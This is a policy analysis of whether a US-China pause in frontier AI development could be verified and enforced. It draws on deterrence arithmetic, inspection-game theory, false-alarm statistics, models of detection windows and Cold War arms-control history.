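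The argument mostly fails for military and intelligence work, because Choussat and Khoja's evidence is about companies, and classified programmes do not publish their results or let staff discuss them with their next employer. Secrecy also varies between countries. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials during the Cold War thought their society's openness put them at a disadvantage, so they favoured inspections, while the more closed Soviet Union resisted them. Chinese officials may likewise feel they have more to lose from inspections than the Americans do.

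A country leading in AI might also have more to lose from inspections, because the side that knows less learns more from equal access. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China favours AI agreements because it is behind and intends to cheat, while American law would hold American companies to the rules. They would rather cut China off from chips, chipmaking tools and other inputs, and they cite estimates that the West could keep control of these for five to ten years.

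This advantage in chips weakens the case against inspectors, though, because they can't take home a data centre. Even if Chinese inspectors learned every American method, China would still have only about a fifth as much computing power as the United States. Dodge and Hochberg also assert that computing time, weights and talent are not "amenable to inspections", in a part of the article that Claude largely wrote, according to their note. They don't discuss the meters, taps and chip counts that people have proposed for the purpose.

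The more serious objection is to the agreement itself. Daley accepts that if a large enough lead in AI would be lasting and decisive, the leader would have no incentive to accept even monitoring. Better inspection methods would not change that. The leader would accept monitoring only if it believed that its lead was temporary or that racing was too dangerous for both sides.

The country that is behind may not welcome inspectors either. Like Britain in 1932, China might not want a rival to see how little it has in stock. American inspectors could also discover how much China's laboratories depend on smuggled chips, and use this to cut off the supply.

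### Sites that no inspector may enter

Choussat and Khoja's inspectors would work in AI companies, but governments have their own data centres. A commenter on an online repost of the article objected that inspectors would not be able to see a classified site, and that national-security officials would resist giving up an advantage in such an important technology.

A commenter defending the plan replied that chip factories are hard to hide, so governments could fairly easily find out where large numbers of chips are. They would not need to know what the chips were doing, because a refusal to reveal it would justify sabotage. The commenter compared this to uranium enrichment, where a country that refuses inspectors faces pressure that can end in the destruction of the plant. Choussat and Khoja have a similar fallback, in which if either side refused access or later withdrew it, the other could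 slow that side's AI development with export controls, sabotage of suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs.

This answer assumes that everyone knows where the chips are. Pressure on sites that refuse inspectors does nothing about hidden sites, which are the hardest thing for monitors to find.

A rule that lets a country sabotage data centres that refuse its inspectors also treats refusal as proof of guilt, the mistake American leaders made about Iraq. An intelligence agency has good reasons to keep foreigners out of its data centre even if it is breaking no agreement. The United States would almost certainly turn Chinese inspectors away from its own classified sites, and China could claim the right to sabotage them under the same rule. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and an attack on computers that also serve the armed forces could look like the start of a war.

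The threat of sabotage would make governments less willing to accept inspections, because an inventory of a country's data centres is also a list of targets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the more willing a government is to attack what its inspectors find, the less access another country can safely give them.

A less dangerous solution would be to leave some sites closed and limit what they contain. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran partly did this. It gave inspectors wide access to reactors and centrifuge plants but none to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman defend this gap, arguing that Iran could not safely have accepted more access and that imperfect transparency may be enough to support a deal.

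For AI, each side could keep an agreed number of chips at sites closed to inspectors, who would check the deliveries but not see the work. On the assumptions used earlier for hidden sites, an allowance of 20,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^25 calculations in about two weeks but would need four years for 10^27. The exemption would therefore ruin an agreement with a threshold of 10^25 but do little harm to one with a threshold of 10^27. Negotiators would have to set an allowance that was large enough for each side's military but still acceptable to the other side, and lower it as better algorithms got more out of each chip.

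## How likely must detection be to deter cheating?

Premise 3 of the sceptics' argument is that an agreement needs monitoring that no government can defeat. This standard may be too high if monitoring only has to deter cheating. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) calls perfect verification impossible and sets the lower goal of making cheating detectable enough, and damaging enough to the cheater, that complying becomes the rational choice.

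### When does cheating pay?

Suppose a government gains G if it cheats and nobody notices, and loses L if the other side catches it. Keeping the agreement counts as zero. If p is the chance that monitoring exposes the violation, then

expected result of cheating = (1 − p) × G − p × L

Cheating stops paying when this falls below zero, which happens when

p > G ÷ (G + L)

Nobody has measured G or L for an AI slowdown, so the figures here and in the rest of the section are illustrations. They show how the required chance of detection, or "bar", depends on the prize and the penalty:

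| Gain if undetected (G) | Loss if caught (L) | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 80% |
| 99 | 1 | 99% |

In the top row, a government would keep the agreement even if it expected to get away with cheating almost four times out of five.

Within one agreement, the chance of detection needed to deter a violation depends on what the violation is worth. If the penalty is always 4, a 2.4 percent chance is enough to deter a minor breach worth 0.1, but deterring a secret project worth 16 takes an 80 percent chance. The most valuable violations tend to need the most chips and people, which makes them easier to detect, although better algorithms are steadily weakening that link.

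The penalty also has to be believable. Suppose the other side would respond to only half the violations it discovered, perhaps because it feared a crisis, and that a cheat who escaped punishment would keep the gain. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating would then rise from 20 percent to 40 percent, because only half of all discoveries would be punished. During the Cold War, the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* criticised American officials on similar grounds, for assuming in the SALT talks on nuclear weapons that the "mere possibility" of detection deterred violations. The formula supports this criticism, because a possibility of detection deters only if it is high enough given the size of the prize and somebody would act on a discovery.

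### Twelve weak checks and one strong attack

Monitoring can clear a 20 percent bar with surprisingly poor instruments. Imagine twelve independent checks, such as power meters, network taps and staff interviews, each with a 5 percent chance of catching a given violation. The chance that at least one of them catches it is

1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%

The checks may not be independent, because a government might find one weakness that defeats all twelve at once, for example in the computers that analyse their results. If such an attack has a 50 percent chance of success, the chance of detection halves to about 23 percent. That is still above the bar, so the monitoring could deter a government that has four times as much to lose as to gain.

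The margin is small, though. The government would cheat if it thought the attack had more than about a 56 percent chance of working. If it expected the other side to respond to only half the violations it found, that threshold would fall to 40 percent, and the government would cheat even if it thought the attack had a 50 percent chance of working.

More checks of the same kind would hardly help. Even a thousand of them could not raise the chance of detection above 50 percent if a single attack had an even chance of defeating them all. Adding one check that the attack cannot reach, such as a spy or a defector, would help more. If that check had a 20 percent chance of exposing the violation, it would raise the overall chance of detection from 23 to 38 percent.

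The 50 percent must also be the government's own estimate. If it could rehearse the attack, it would go ahead only once it was certain of success, and the twelve checks would then pose no risk to it. Deterrence therefore depends on keeping the government unsure, so inspectors have a reason to vary their equipment and keep some of their methods secret. Failed attacks may also leave evidence of tampering. If half did, the chance of detection in the example would rise from 23 to about 36 percent.

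### When the prize is worth almost any penalty

A government would be much harder to deter if it believed a lead in AI would permanently settle the contest between the great powers. With G at 99 and L at 1, the chance of detection would have to reach 99 percent. Inspectors would need about 90 independent checks, each with a 5 percent chance of catching the cheating, and the chance of one attack defeating them all would have to stay below 1 percent. That is close to the immunity required by premise 3. A decisive lead would also shrink the penalty, since nobody could do much to punish the winner.

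The formula assumes that discovery cancels the gain. Cankaya's draft for MIRI uses a stricter rule from cryptography, in which the chance of detection times the loss from being caught must exceed the expected gain, or p > G ÷ L. This rule suits a cheater who keeps the gain even after being caught. With G at 1 and L at 4, the required chance of detection rises only from 20 to 25 percent. But with G at 99 and L at 1, no monitoring would be good enough, because the gain would exceed the loss even if discovery were certain. Which rule applies depends on whether discovery comes early enough to stop the project.

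Some American officials talk about AI as a prize of this kind. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that President Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads in AI "wins". David Sacks, a top AI adviser to Trump, said of China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", and warned against handing it "the whole ball game". Being unable to verify means that p is low, and engineers might raise it. But if "the whole ball game" is at stake, G is enormous, and even much better monitoring might not be enough to deter cheating.

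Each side also has to guess how much the other would gain by cheating. Suppose American officials think China's gain from cheating is equally likely to be a quarter of its loss from being caught or four times that loss. Monitoring with a 46 percent chance of detection would deter China in the first case but not the second, and only a chance above 80 percent would deter it in both. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) analyses treaties in which one side is unsure of the other's payoffs, and describes an earlier approach that aimed to maximise "excess deterrence". Sceptics who can't tell how much China wants to win therefore have some reason to ask for more than the minimum chance of detection, though not for perfect detection.

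### What inspection games prove

Game theorists have worked on this problem since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned the first serious studies. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as a model in which an inspector checks whether another party is meeting an obligation it may want to break. The models assume that a cheat chooses violations with the inspector's likely behaviour in mind.

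*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) begins with ticket inspections in Munich, where a passenger can pay the fare or risk a fine. Dodging loses money on average once the chance of inspection exceeds the fare divided by the fine. For a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60, that is 5 percent. The deterrence condition gives the same answer, since a dodger either saves 3 euros or ends up 57 euros worse off than an honest passenger. Munich's real figures roughly fitted this result, but fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus suspects this was partly because habitual dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone. A government that knew when inspectors were coming would have the same advantage.

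The arms control version replaces the passenger with a state and yields the deterrence condition given above. If the chance of detection exceeds the threshold, complying is the state's only equilibrium strategy, meaning it could not do better by cheating as long as the inspector kept inspecting. The proof leaves out the cost of inspections and assumes that both sides know the payoffs and that monitoring produces no false alarms.

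Arms control officials have complained that such models treat states that have ratified a treaty as potential cheats. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show that complying is a state's best choice without working out what the state would get by cheating.

The theory can also guide where to send inspectors. Avenhaus reports that inspectors should put more effort into the places where cheating would be most profitable, and that cheats will concentrate there too. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (2011) extends the theory to dividing inspectors among several states to deter cheating. In a slowdown, visiting every data centre equally often would probably waste effort on sites too small to matter.

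Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, asks what sustains an agreement when no third party can enforce it. The United States and China would be in this position, and would have to punish each other's violations themselves. Wittman models countries moving either at the same time or in turn, and derives how better verification technology affects how likely they are to cheat and how often they use the technology. Paradoxically, he finds that countries will use the technology less often as it improves.

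In the ticket model, if a 20 percent chance of detection is needed to deter a government and an inspection catches 40 percent of violations, inspectors have to visit half the time. If a new method catches 80 percent, they need to visit only a quarter of the time. An inspectorate that makes few visits may therefore still be deterring violations effectively.

### What if the alarm is false?

Real monitors sometimes accuse an innocent party, and Avenhaus shows that these false alarms can keep inspections from deterring all cheating. Suppose a false alarm leaves both sides worse off. If the inspected state never cheated, every alarm would be false, so the inspector would do better not to inspect. But then the state could cheat safely. When detection is good enough, the model's equilibrium is for the state to cheat occasionally and the inspector to inspect only some of the time.

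The inspector can escape this by announcing a fixed policy in advance, including the alarm's sensitivity, and convincing the state that it will follow the policy whatever happens. The state then has no reason to cheat. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. Avenhaus and Canty's chapter *Inspector Leadership* (2009) points out that both sides want to avoid false alarms, so their interests are not wholly opposed. The need for a credible commitment is an argument for writing the inspection schedule into an AI treaty, where a government tired of false alarms can't easily drop it.

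A worked example shows how much an alarm is worth. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a site is cheating. The monitor raises an alarm at 80 percent of cheating sites and, by mistake, at 5 percent of honest ones. Among 1,000 such sites:

- 100 are cheating, and 80 of them set off an alarm.
- 900 are honest, and 45 of them set off an alarm.

Of the 125 alarms, 80 are genuine, so an alarm means cheating about 64 percent of the time. That would justify a visit but hardly sabotage. If a second method with the same error rates and no shared cause of error also raised an alarm, the probability of cheating would rise to about 97 percent.

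Good deterrence makes alarms harder to interpret. If fear of detection reduced the share of cheating sites from 10 percent to 1 percent, only 14 percent of the same monitor's alarms would come from cheating sites. O'Neill makes this point in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, about American officials who wanted unambiguous evidence of Soviet compliance. A better system gives inspectors more reason to trust an alarm, but it also deters cheating, which makes a real violation less likely. Ambiguous evidence therefore doesn't prove that a verification system is bad.

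False alarms are a bigger problem for the twelve weak checks. If each check had a 5 percent chance of flagging a party, whether or not it was cheating, honest parties and cheats would both have a 46 percent chance of setting off at least one alarm. Inspectors would learn nothing from an alarm, and a country that punished every alarm would deter nobody, because complying would carry the same risk of punishment as cheating. If the false alarm rate were 0.5 percent per check, only about 6 percent of honest parties would set off an alarm, compared with 46 percent of cheats. A weak check is useful if it flags honest parties much less often than cheats.

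The MIRI design relies on a cheat having to escape notice every time. A critic in an online discussion objected that this works only if an alarm means cheating, and the design's AI inspectors will raise false alarms. A cheat could keep its violations within the normal level of false alarms and let the inspectors learn to ignore them, so it would not have to evade the checks.

The draft partly answers the critic. Cankaya acknowledges that deterrence weakens if a cheat can pass off an anomaly as a malfunction, and wants tests to identify the usual false alarms and their causes. The two sides would agree on a limit for unexplained faults and on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations, which would have to end in a finding of either error or malice. But the draft doesn't specify what those investigations would involve, so the critic has found a gap.

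Statistics can partly make up for false alarms. Suppose inspectors make 1,000 checks a day and 5 percent give false alarms, or about 50. If the host falsifies 1 percent of its records and the checks catch 80 percent of the false ones, the daily total rises to between 57 and 58. Chance could easily explain one such day. But over 30 days the inspectors would see about 1,725 alarms instead of 1,500, a difference about six times as large as the usual random variation. They would know that something was wrong, though not which alarms were genuine. This works only if they have a reliable figure for the normal rate, and a host could inflate that figure from the start by keeping its honest work untidy enough to trigger false alarms.

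### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

In every case discussed so far, the inspected government could gain by cheating. Whether it could in a slowdown depends on what kind of game the two countries are playing.

Babic and Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), think competition over AI resembles a stag hunt more than a race. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back.

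Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show how one model can produce either game. Two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The first to build it receives A and the other receives B. A country that stays cautious while its rival speeds up has a chance x of arriving first, which is less than one half. If either country speeds up, both pay a cost c for the danger this creates, such as losing control of the system. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

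(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

and a coordination game of the stag-hunt kind if c is larger. The left-hand side is what a country gains on average by racing against a cautious rival, before counting the danger.

For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 25 percent, so that racing alone is worth 20 before the danger. One country's results would then be:

| What the countries do | Danger costs 10 | Danger costs 30 |
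|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It races and the other holds back | 70 | 50 |
| It holds back and the other races | 30 | 10 |
| Both race | 50 | 30 |

When the loss from the danger is 10, the country is in a prisoner's dilemma, and monitoring has to deter it from cheating. It gains 10 if it cheats undetected. If the other side finds out in time and resumes racing, the country ends up with 50 instead of 60, a loss of 10, so the chance of timely detection needed to deter cheating is 50 percent. The threat to resume racing is believable because the other side would get 50 by racing and only 30 by continuing to hold back. Sanctions that reduced the cheating country's payoff by a further 30 would lower the required chance to 20 percent, but only if the other side was willing to impose them.

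When the danger counts as a loss of 30, a country that trusted the other to hold back would lose 10 by cheating, so it would need no deterrent. It would still need reassurance, because holding back is the better choice only if the country is more than 67 percent sure that its rival is doing the same. If the danger counted as a loss of 100, it would need to be only 20 percent sure. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation needs some means of verification in both games, because a country that expects its rival to speed up will do so too.

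Two articles on the website Just Security are optimistic. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they add that frontier development can be constrained in ways that others can verify and independently audit.

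*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a much more pessimistic model. The United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the outcome worse. Conditions for cooperation can emerge only when Root includes the growing risk of a catastrophe that would harm both countries.

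So the disagreement is largely about how dangerous racing is compared with how valuable winning would be. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, calculates that if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt once the chance of doom passes 10 percent. One reader replied that a leader might value victory as highly as they feared doom, partly because advanced AI might let them live far longer. The threshold would then be 50 percent, which is higher than most public estimates of the chance of doom by heads of AI companies.

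Martin and Kelly are therefore right about governments that think the shared danger outweighs the advantage of winning. Trump's remarks about the leading nation do not sound like they come from such a government. It is harder to tell what Beijing believes. Sacks says China has "already rejected" a slowdown, while Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, speaks of a growing need for cooperation.

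Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the danger the same way, but they may not. Suppose one government rates the danger at 10 and the other at 30. With the payoffs in the table and no extra sanctions, monitoring would need to have a more than 50 percent chance of catching the less worried government if it cheated, and to leave the more worried one at least 67 percent sure that its rival was holding back.

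## Would cheating be found in time to respond?

Detection deters a government only if being discovered would make it lose what it gained by cheating. Suppose inspectors prove that a country has secretly trained a forbidden model, but the training finished last month and the country has since copied the model to a dozen military sites. Daley's article in War on the Rocks calls a discovery at this stage "information, not a warning". The other side could cut off trade or destroy the data centre that did the training, but the country would still have the model.

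Inspectors therefore have a deadline, and a simple timeline shows where it comes from:

- Month 0: a government secretly resumes forbidden development.
- Month 7: the other side finds out.
- Month 9: the other side's response takes effect, after two months of preparation.
- Month 12: the cheater gains a lead that no response can undo.

The response window is the time between the discovery and the point at which a response no longer helps. In this case it was five months, and the response took two months, so it came in time. If the discovery had come in month 11, the response would have been too late, however good the evidence.

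In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan measures the window slightly differently, counting from the start of the cheating and subtracting the time the response takes. In the timeline above, inspectors would have 10 months to find the violation. Gan's definition is more useful for designing monitoring, so this report uses it from here on.

### Why a halted leader stays ahead longer than expected

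Gan imagines a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader's ideas. Copying is fastest when there is a lot to copy, so Gan assumes it closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stops and the follower continues, copying slows as the gap narrows, and the follower must close the last of the gap mostly through its own research.

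Let *a* be the progress the follower makes each month by its own research, *G* the gap when the leader stops, and δ the share of the gap that copying closes each month. If *a* stays constant, then

months needed to catch up = (1 ÷ δ) × ln(1 + δ*G* ÷ *a*)

For example, suppose the follower is 30 units behind the leader and covers 1 unit a month through its own research and 4 by copying. At 5 units a month, it is six months behind. After the leader stops, copying slows to 2 units a month by the time the gap has halved and to almost nothing at the end, so catching up takes about 12 months instead of six.

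In the main example, Gan assumes the same six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time, taking both numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. From these, Gan infers that copying must account for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress, a share nobody has measured. In the simple formula, if the follower were eight months behind and still needed 12 months to catch up, copying would account for only 58 percent of its progress.

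### How a pause uses up the window

If both countries pause, the gap between their models stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling it doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later in the pause therefore needs less time to catch up: 12 months if it starts immediately, 8.61 months if it starts after a year and 5.74 months if it starts after two. Inspectors who could find any violation within 10 months would be quick enough if cheating began on the first day of the pause, but too slow if it began a year later.

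To work out how long an agreement could last, Gan gives each country the following payoffs:

| What happens | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| It cheats, and the other side does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both countries keep the pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It keeps the pause while the other gets away with cheating | 0.6 |

If one country discovers in time that the other is cheating, it resumes its own development, and both get 1.0, as they would from racing. A cheater therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails. By the deterrence condition in the previous section, the chance of timely discovery must be at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or 32 percent.

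Let *m* be the strength of the monitoring, measured as the average number of times a month it would expose a continuing violation, and let *w* be the window in months. The chance of a discovery within the window is 1 − e^(−*mw*), which reaches 32 percent when *m* × *w* is 0.383. Monitoring is strong enough to deter cheating if

*m* ≥ 0.383 ÷ *w*

so halving the window doubles the monitoring needed. But monitoring also has to be cheap enough for both countries to want the agreement. Gan sets its cost to each country at 27 × *m*. Since the pause is worth only 1.5 more than racing, neither country will pay more than that, which means

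*m* ≤ 1.5 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.0556

Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months (0.383 ÷ 0.0556). The follower's window shrinks to that length 18.9 months into the pause.

| Months into the pause | Follower's window (months) | Average time to a discovery, if monitoring is just strong enough to deter (months) | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
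| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.70 |

At month 24, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would be so burdensome that both countries would do better by racing, which has a payoff of 1.0. Even before month 18.9, an agreement is possible but not guaranteed, because a country that expects the other to race will race too.

The average times to a discovery are much longer than the windows because a 32 percent chance of discovery within the window is enough to deter cheating. A government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that to 10 percent would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as the two countries would be willing to pay for, even at the start of the pause. Gan's agreement therefore deters cheating but does not give reliable warning of it, so a sceptic who wants that warning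 would reject the agreement from the first day.

### What moves the date

Gan varies the assumptions one at a time:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which an agreement is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The response takes one month to carry out | 14.8 |
| The response takes two months to carry out | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
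| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never possible |

Joint safety research helps by making the pause less dangerous. Gan assumes it cuts the chance of a catastrophe under the agreement from 10 to 6.8 percent. Cheating then becomes less tempting, and both countries will pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is long enough.

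Gan's example ends at month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause, but the agreement does not break down then. A follower that started cheating after that would not have time to catch up before the leader resumed work on schedule.

A follower with as much computing power as the leader relies on its own research, which doesn't slow down as the gap closes. It catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. An agreement between such rivals could start only if monitoring became cheaper. At half the cost, a window of 3.45 months would be enough.

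Taking two months to organise a response shortens the agreement by eight months, so governments would do well to decide before the pause begins how they will respond to cheating.

### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan calls the calibration illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and on controlling the future, so these dates are not forecasts. Gan also assumes the cost of monitoring and assumes that monitors never raise a false alarm.

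That cost includes resources but not lost secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of its own proposal. If stronger monitoring exposes more secrets, governments would have to give up more of them as the window shrinks during the pause, and the agreement would end sooner than Gan calculates.

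Other assumptions make the model too pessimistic. Gan treats being overtaken as a decisive defeat, but in the same simulation a leader that ignored the cheating for all 36 months would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to copy and slows down. Month 18.9 therefore matters only if even a temporary lead is valuable, for example because the follower could use it straight away.

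Gan also assumes that the cheater runs its whole normal programme in secret, but a hidden site would have only some of the cheater's chips. If the follower in the simple example used a twentieth of its chips at a hidden site, its own research would run at about 22 percent of the usual speed under Gan's rule for research capacity. It would then need about 22 months to catch up instead of 12, assuming it could still copy as fast as before. Secret work at declared sites is the more urgent danger because most of the chips are there.

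Gan's finding that the window shrinks is more reliable than the dates. In every variation Gan tests that starts with a window, the window is shorter after two years. This result depends on both countries continuing to add chips, which an agreement could forbid.

### Could Plan A's pause last five years?

Gan presents the model as a test for "Plan A", a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. The project's *AI 2040* describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

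The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them into data centres that both sides audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the project, says the group expects to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips and that the monitoring devices would take one or two years to prepare. For the rest, a comment on *additional research for plan a* quotes the group's estimate that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The middle estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, far more than the hidden sites discussed earlier would hold, because the world would have many more chips by 2029.

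Astral Codex Ten reports that a project of this size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, defends this kind of estimate in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He argues that if the hidden chips could produce superintelligence in two years, the declared ones could do it in a few months, so a race without any agreement would be even more frightening. That is a good reason to prefer Plan A to a race, but it does not show that anyone would find the hidden project in time.

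Plan A aims to detect cheating at declared sites almost immediately. Kokotajlo worries that a company visited by auditors once a month could do whatever it liked between visits, or pass off dangerous work as harmless safety research. AI companies would therefore publish their research logs in real time, and rival companies and foreign governments would check them. The group expects the initial monitoring hardware to cost less than $10 billion, and later devices to add 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre. If these estimates are right, Gan's figure for the cost of monitoring may be much too high.

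However, Plan A would also narrow the gap between the two countries, because it publishes research and lets other countries catch up. If the two are equal, a country that cheats takes the lead on the first day, so Gan asks how long it would need to build a decisive lead. If a decisive lead takes as much progress as a country makes in its first 12 months at full speed, the window starts at 12 months and an agreement is possible until month 12.4.

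Extending Gan's formula to month 60, the end of a five-year pause, gives a window of about 16 days, because research capacity would have doubled five times. If computing power doubled once a year instead of twice, the window would be about two and a half months. With Gan's payoffs, the agreement could last five years only if monitoring cost about a thirteenth of the assumed amount in the faster case, or about a third in the slower one. Live logs might cost that little. But in the faster case, a government that took a month to organise its response would act too late even if it discovered the cheating on the first day. These figures are only a rough guide, since Gan's pause starts at an earlier stage of AI development than Plan A's.

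Critics call the chips that accumulate during a pause "dry tinder" because both countries could race much faster than before the pause if the deal collapsed. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* warns that a pause could therefore leave the world worse off if it failed to reduce the danger. The researcher Tom Davidson suggests limiting the growth of computing power while letting software improve. This would stop Gan's clock, but better algorithms would make small hidden sites more dangerous. Kokotajlo finds the idea reasonable but prefers to limit software, because governments can destroy chips but can't uninvent an algorithm.

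Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the group's own analysis gives the agreement a roughly 48 percent chance of breaking down or being seriously impaired within ten years.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Finding a violation in time helps only if the other side then acts. In Gan's model, the other side's threat to resume development is believable because a country whose rival is cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting.

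That comparison depends on how dangerous a race is. The payoffs assume a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but Gan's own simulation estimates 80 percent. At 80 percent, the leader would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to race is not believable and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough to make the threat believable, but the agreement can last only until month 10.4. The governments with the strongest reason to want a slowdown may therefore be the least able to make a believable threat to end it.

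The United States could also cut off China's supply of chips and chipmaking equipment. China would probably believe this threat because the United States already restricts both, but those restrictions also leave less to take away. Chips that China had already installed would keep running. Gan finds that even measures taken before any cheating delay the follower only slightly. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to the 12 it needs to catch up, and halving the rate of copying adds 2.9. Chip controls are therefore more useful as preparation than as punishment, and IFP recommends tightening them now to give the United States more time. The finding on copying is a problem for Plan A and whole-lab inspection, because both would make copying easier.

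Trade sanctions suit smaller violations. In War on the Rocks, Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on graduated consequences, such as stricter inspections and the loss of market access. Kokotajlo gives the example of a Chinese company developing AI that learns on the job, which American regulators consider dangerous and Chinese regulators do not. The United States might respond with tariffs. But tariffs work slowly and would do little to deter a government that expected to win a decisive lead within weeks.

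Destroying the other side's chips would be quick enough even if there were very little time to respond. Plan A calls its version "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country can disable the data centres that the other has built since the deal. The chips could need a regular code from the rival country to keep working. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build in Canada, where the rival could seize them. Kokotajlo wants to avoid China having to fire missiles at data centres outside Washington, which could easily start a world war. He admits that even Plan A's version might lead to one.

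It is also doubtful that anyone would use this power. The podcast's host, Luisa Rodriguez, says a country that destroyed its rival's chips would expect to lose its own in return, along with much of its economy. A government might therefore cheat, betting that its rival would not dare to respond. Kokotajlo replies that the losses should be huge, so that nobody destroys chips over a trade dispute. But he accepts that a country might cheat anyway if its project seemed only moderately dangerous, expecting the others not to carry out their threat. Destruction is also a poor response to a hidden site, because it would remove the declared chips and leave the secret project with weaker competitors.

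The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* compares this with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar can detect a missile launch. A dangerous advance in AI gives no such signal, so governments would have to rely on experts who disagree with each other. Leaders might then doubt that a rival would carry out its threat in response to dangerous AI, and fear that it would do so for some other reason. If China's economy depended less on AI chips, for example, it might gain by destroying both countries' supplies. The critique also says that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. A reply from Plan A's side asks for better suggestions and says that even a loose arrangement would be better than none.

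The codes might help to fill that gap. If a country could withhold them from a single data centre for a week while inspectors investigated, it could stop a suspicious training run at once and restart the chips if the suspicion proved wrong. Other countries would find that threat easier to believe than a threat to destroy a whole industry. Withholding codes would work only on chips that need them, so a hidden site full of older chips would keep running.

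## What standard of verification did earlier arms agreements begin with?

If an agreement needs monitoring that no government can defeat, governments should have waited for such monitoring before signing earlier arms agreements. The United States proposed something like this order in 1946, when it offered to hand control of its atomic programme to an international authority in stages, as a system of checks came into operation. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the opposite, banning nuclear weapons first and working out how to check the ban afterwards. Neither plan was adopted. According to *The politics of verification*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), a Soviet ambassador later complained that the two sides were arguing about how to preserve a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods.

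Over the next half-century the two countries signed agreements with anything from no inspections at all to inspectors living beside a missile factory.

### Three inspections or seven

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. By the end of the year, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped testing while they negotiated a permanent ban, even though nobody had built the posts. The pause lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union openly resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003).

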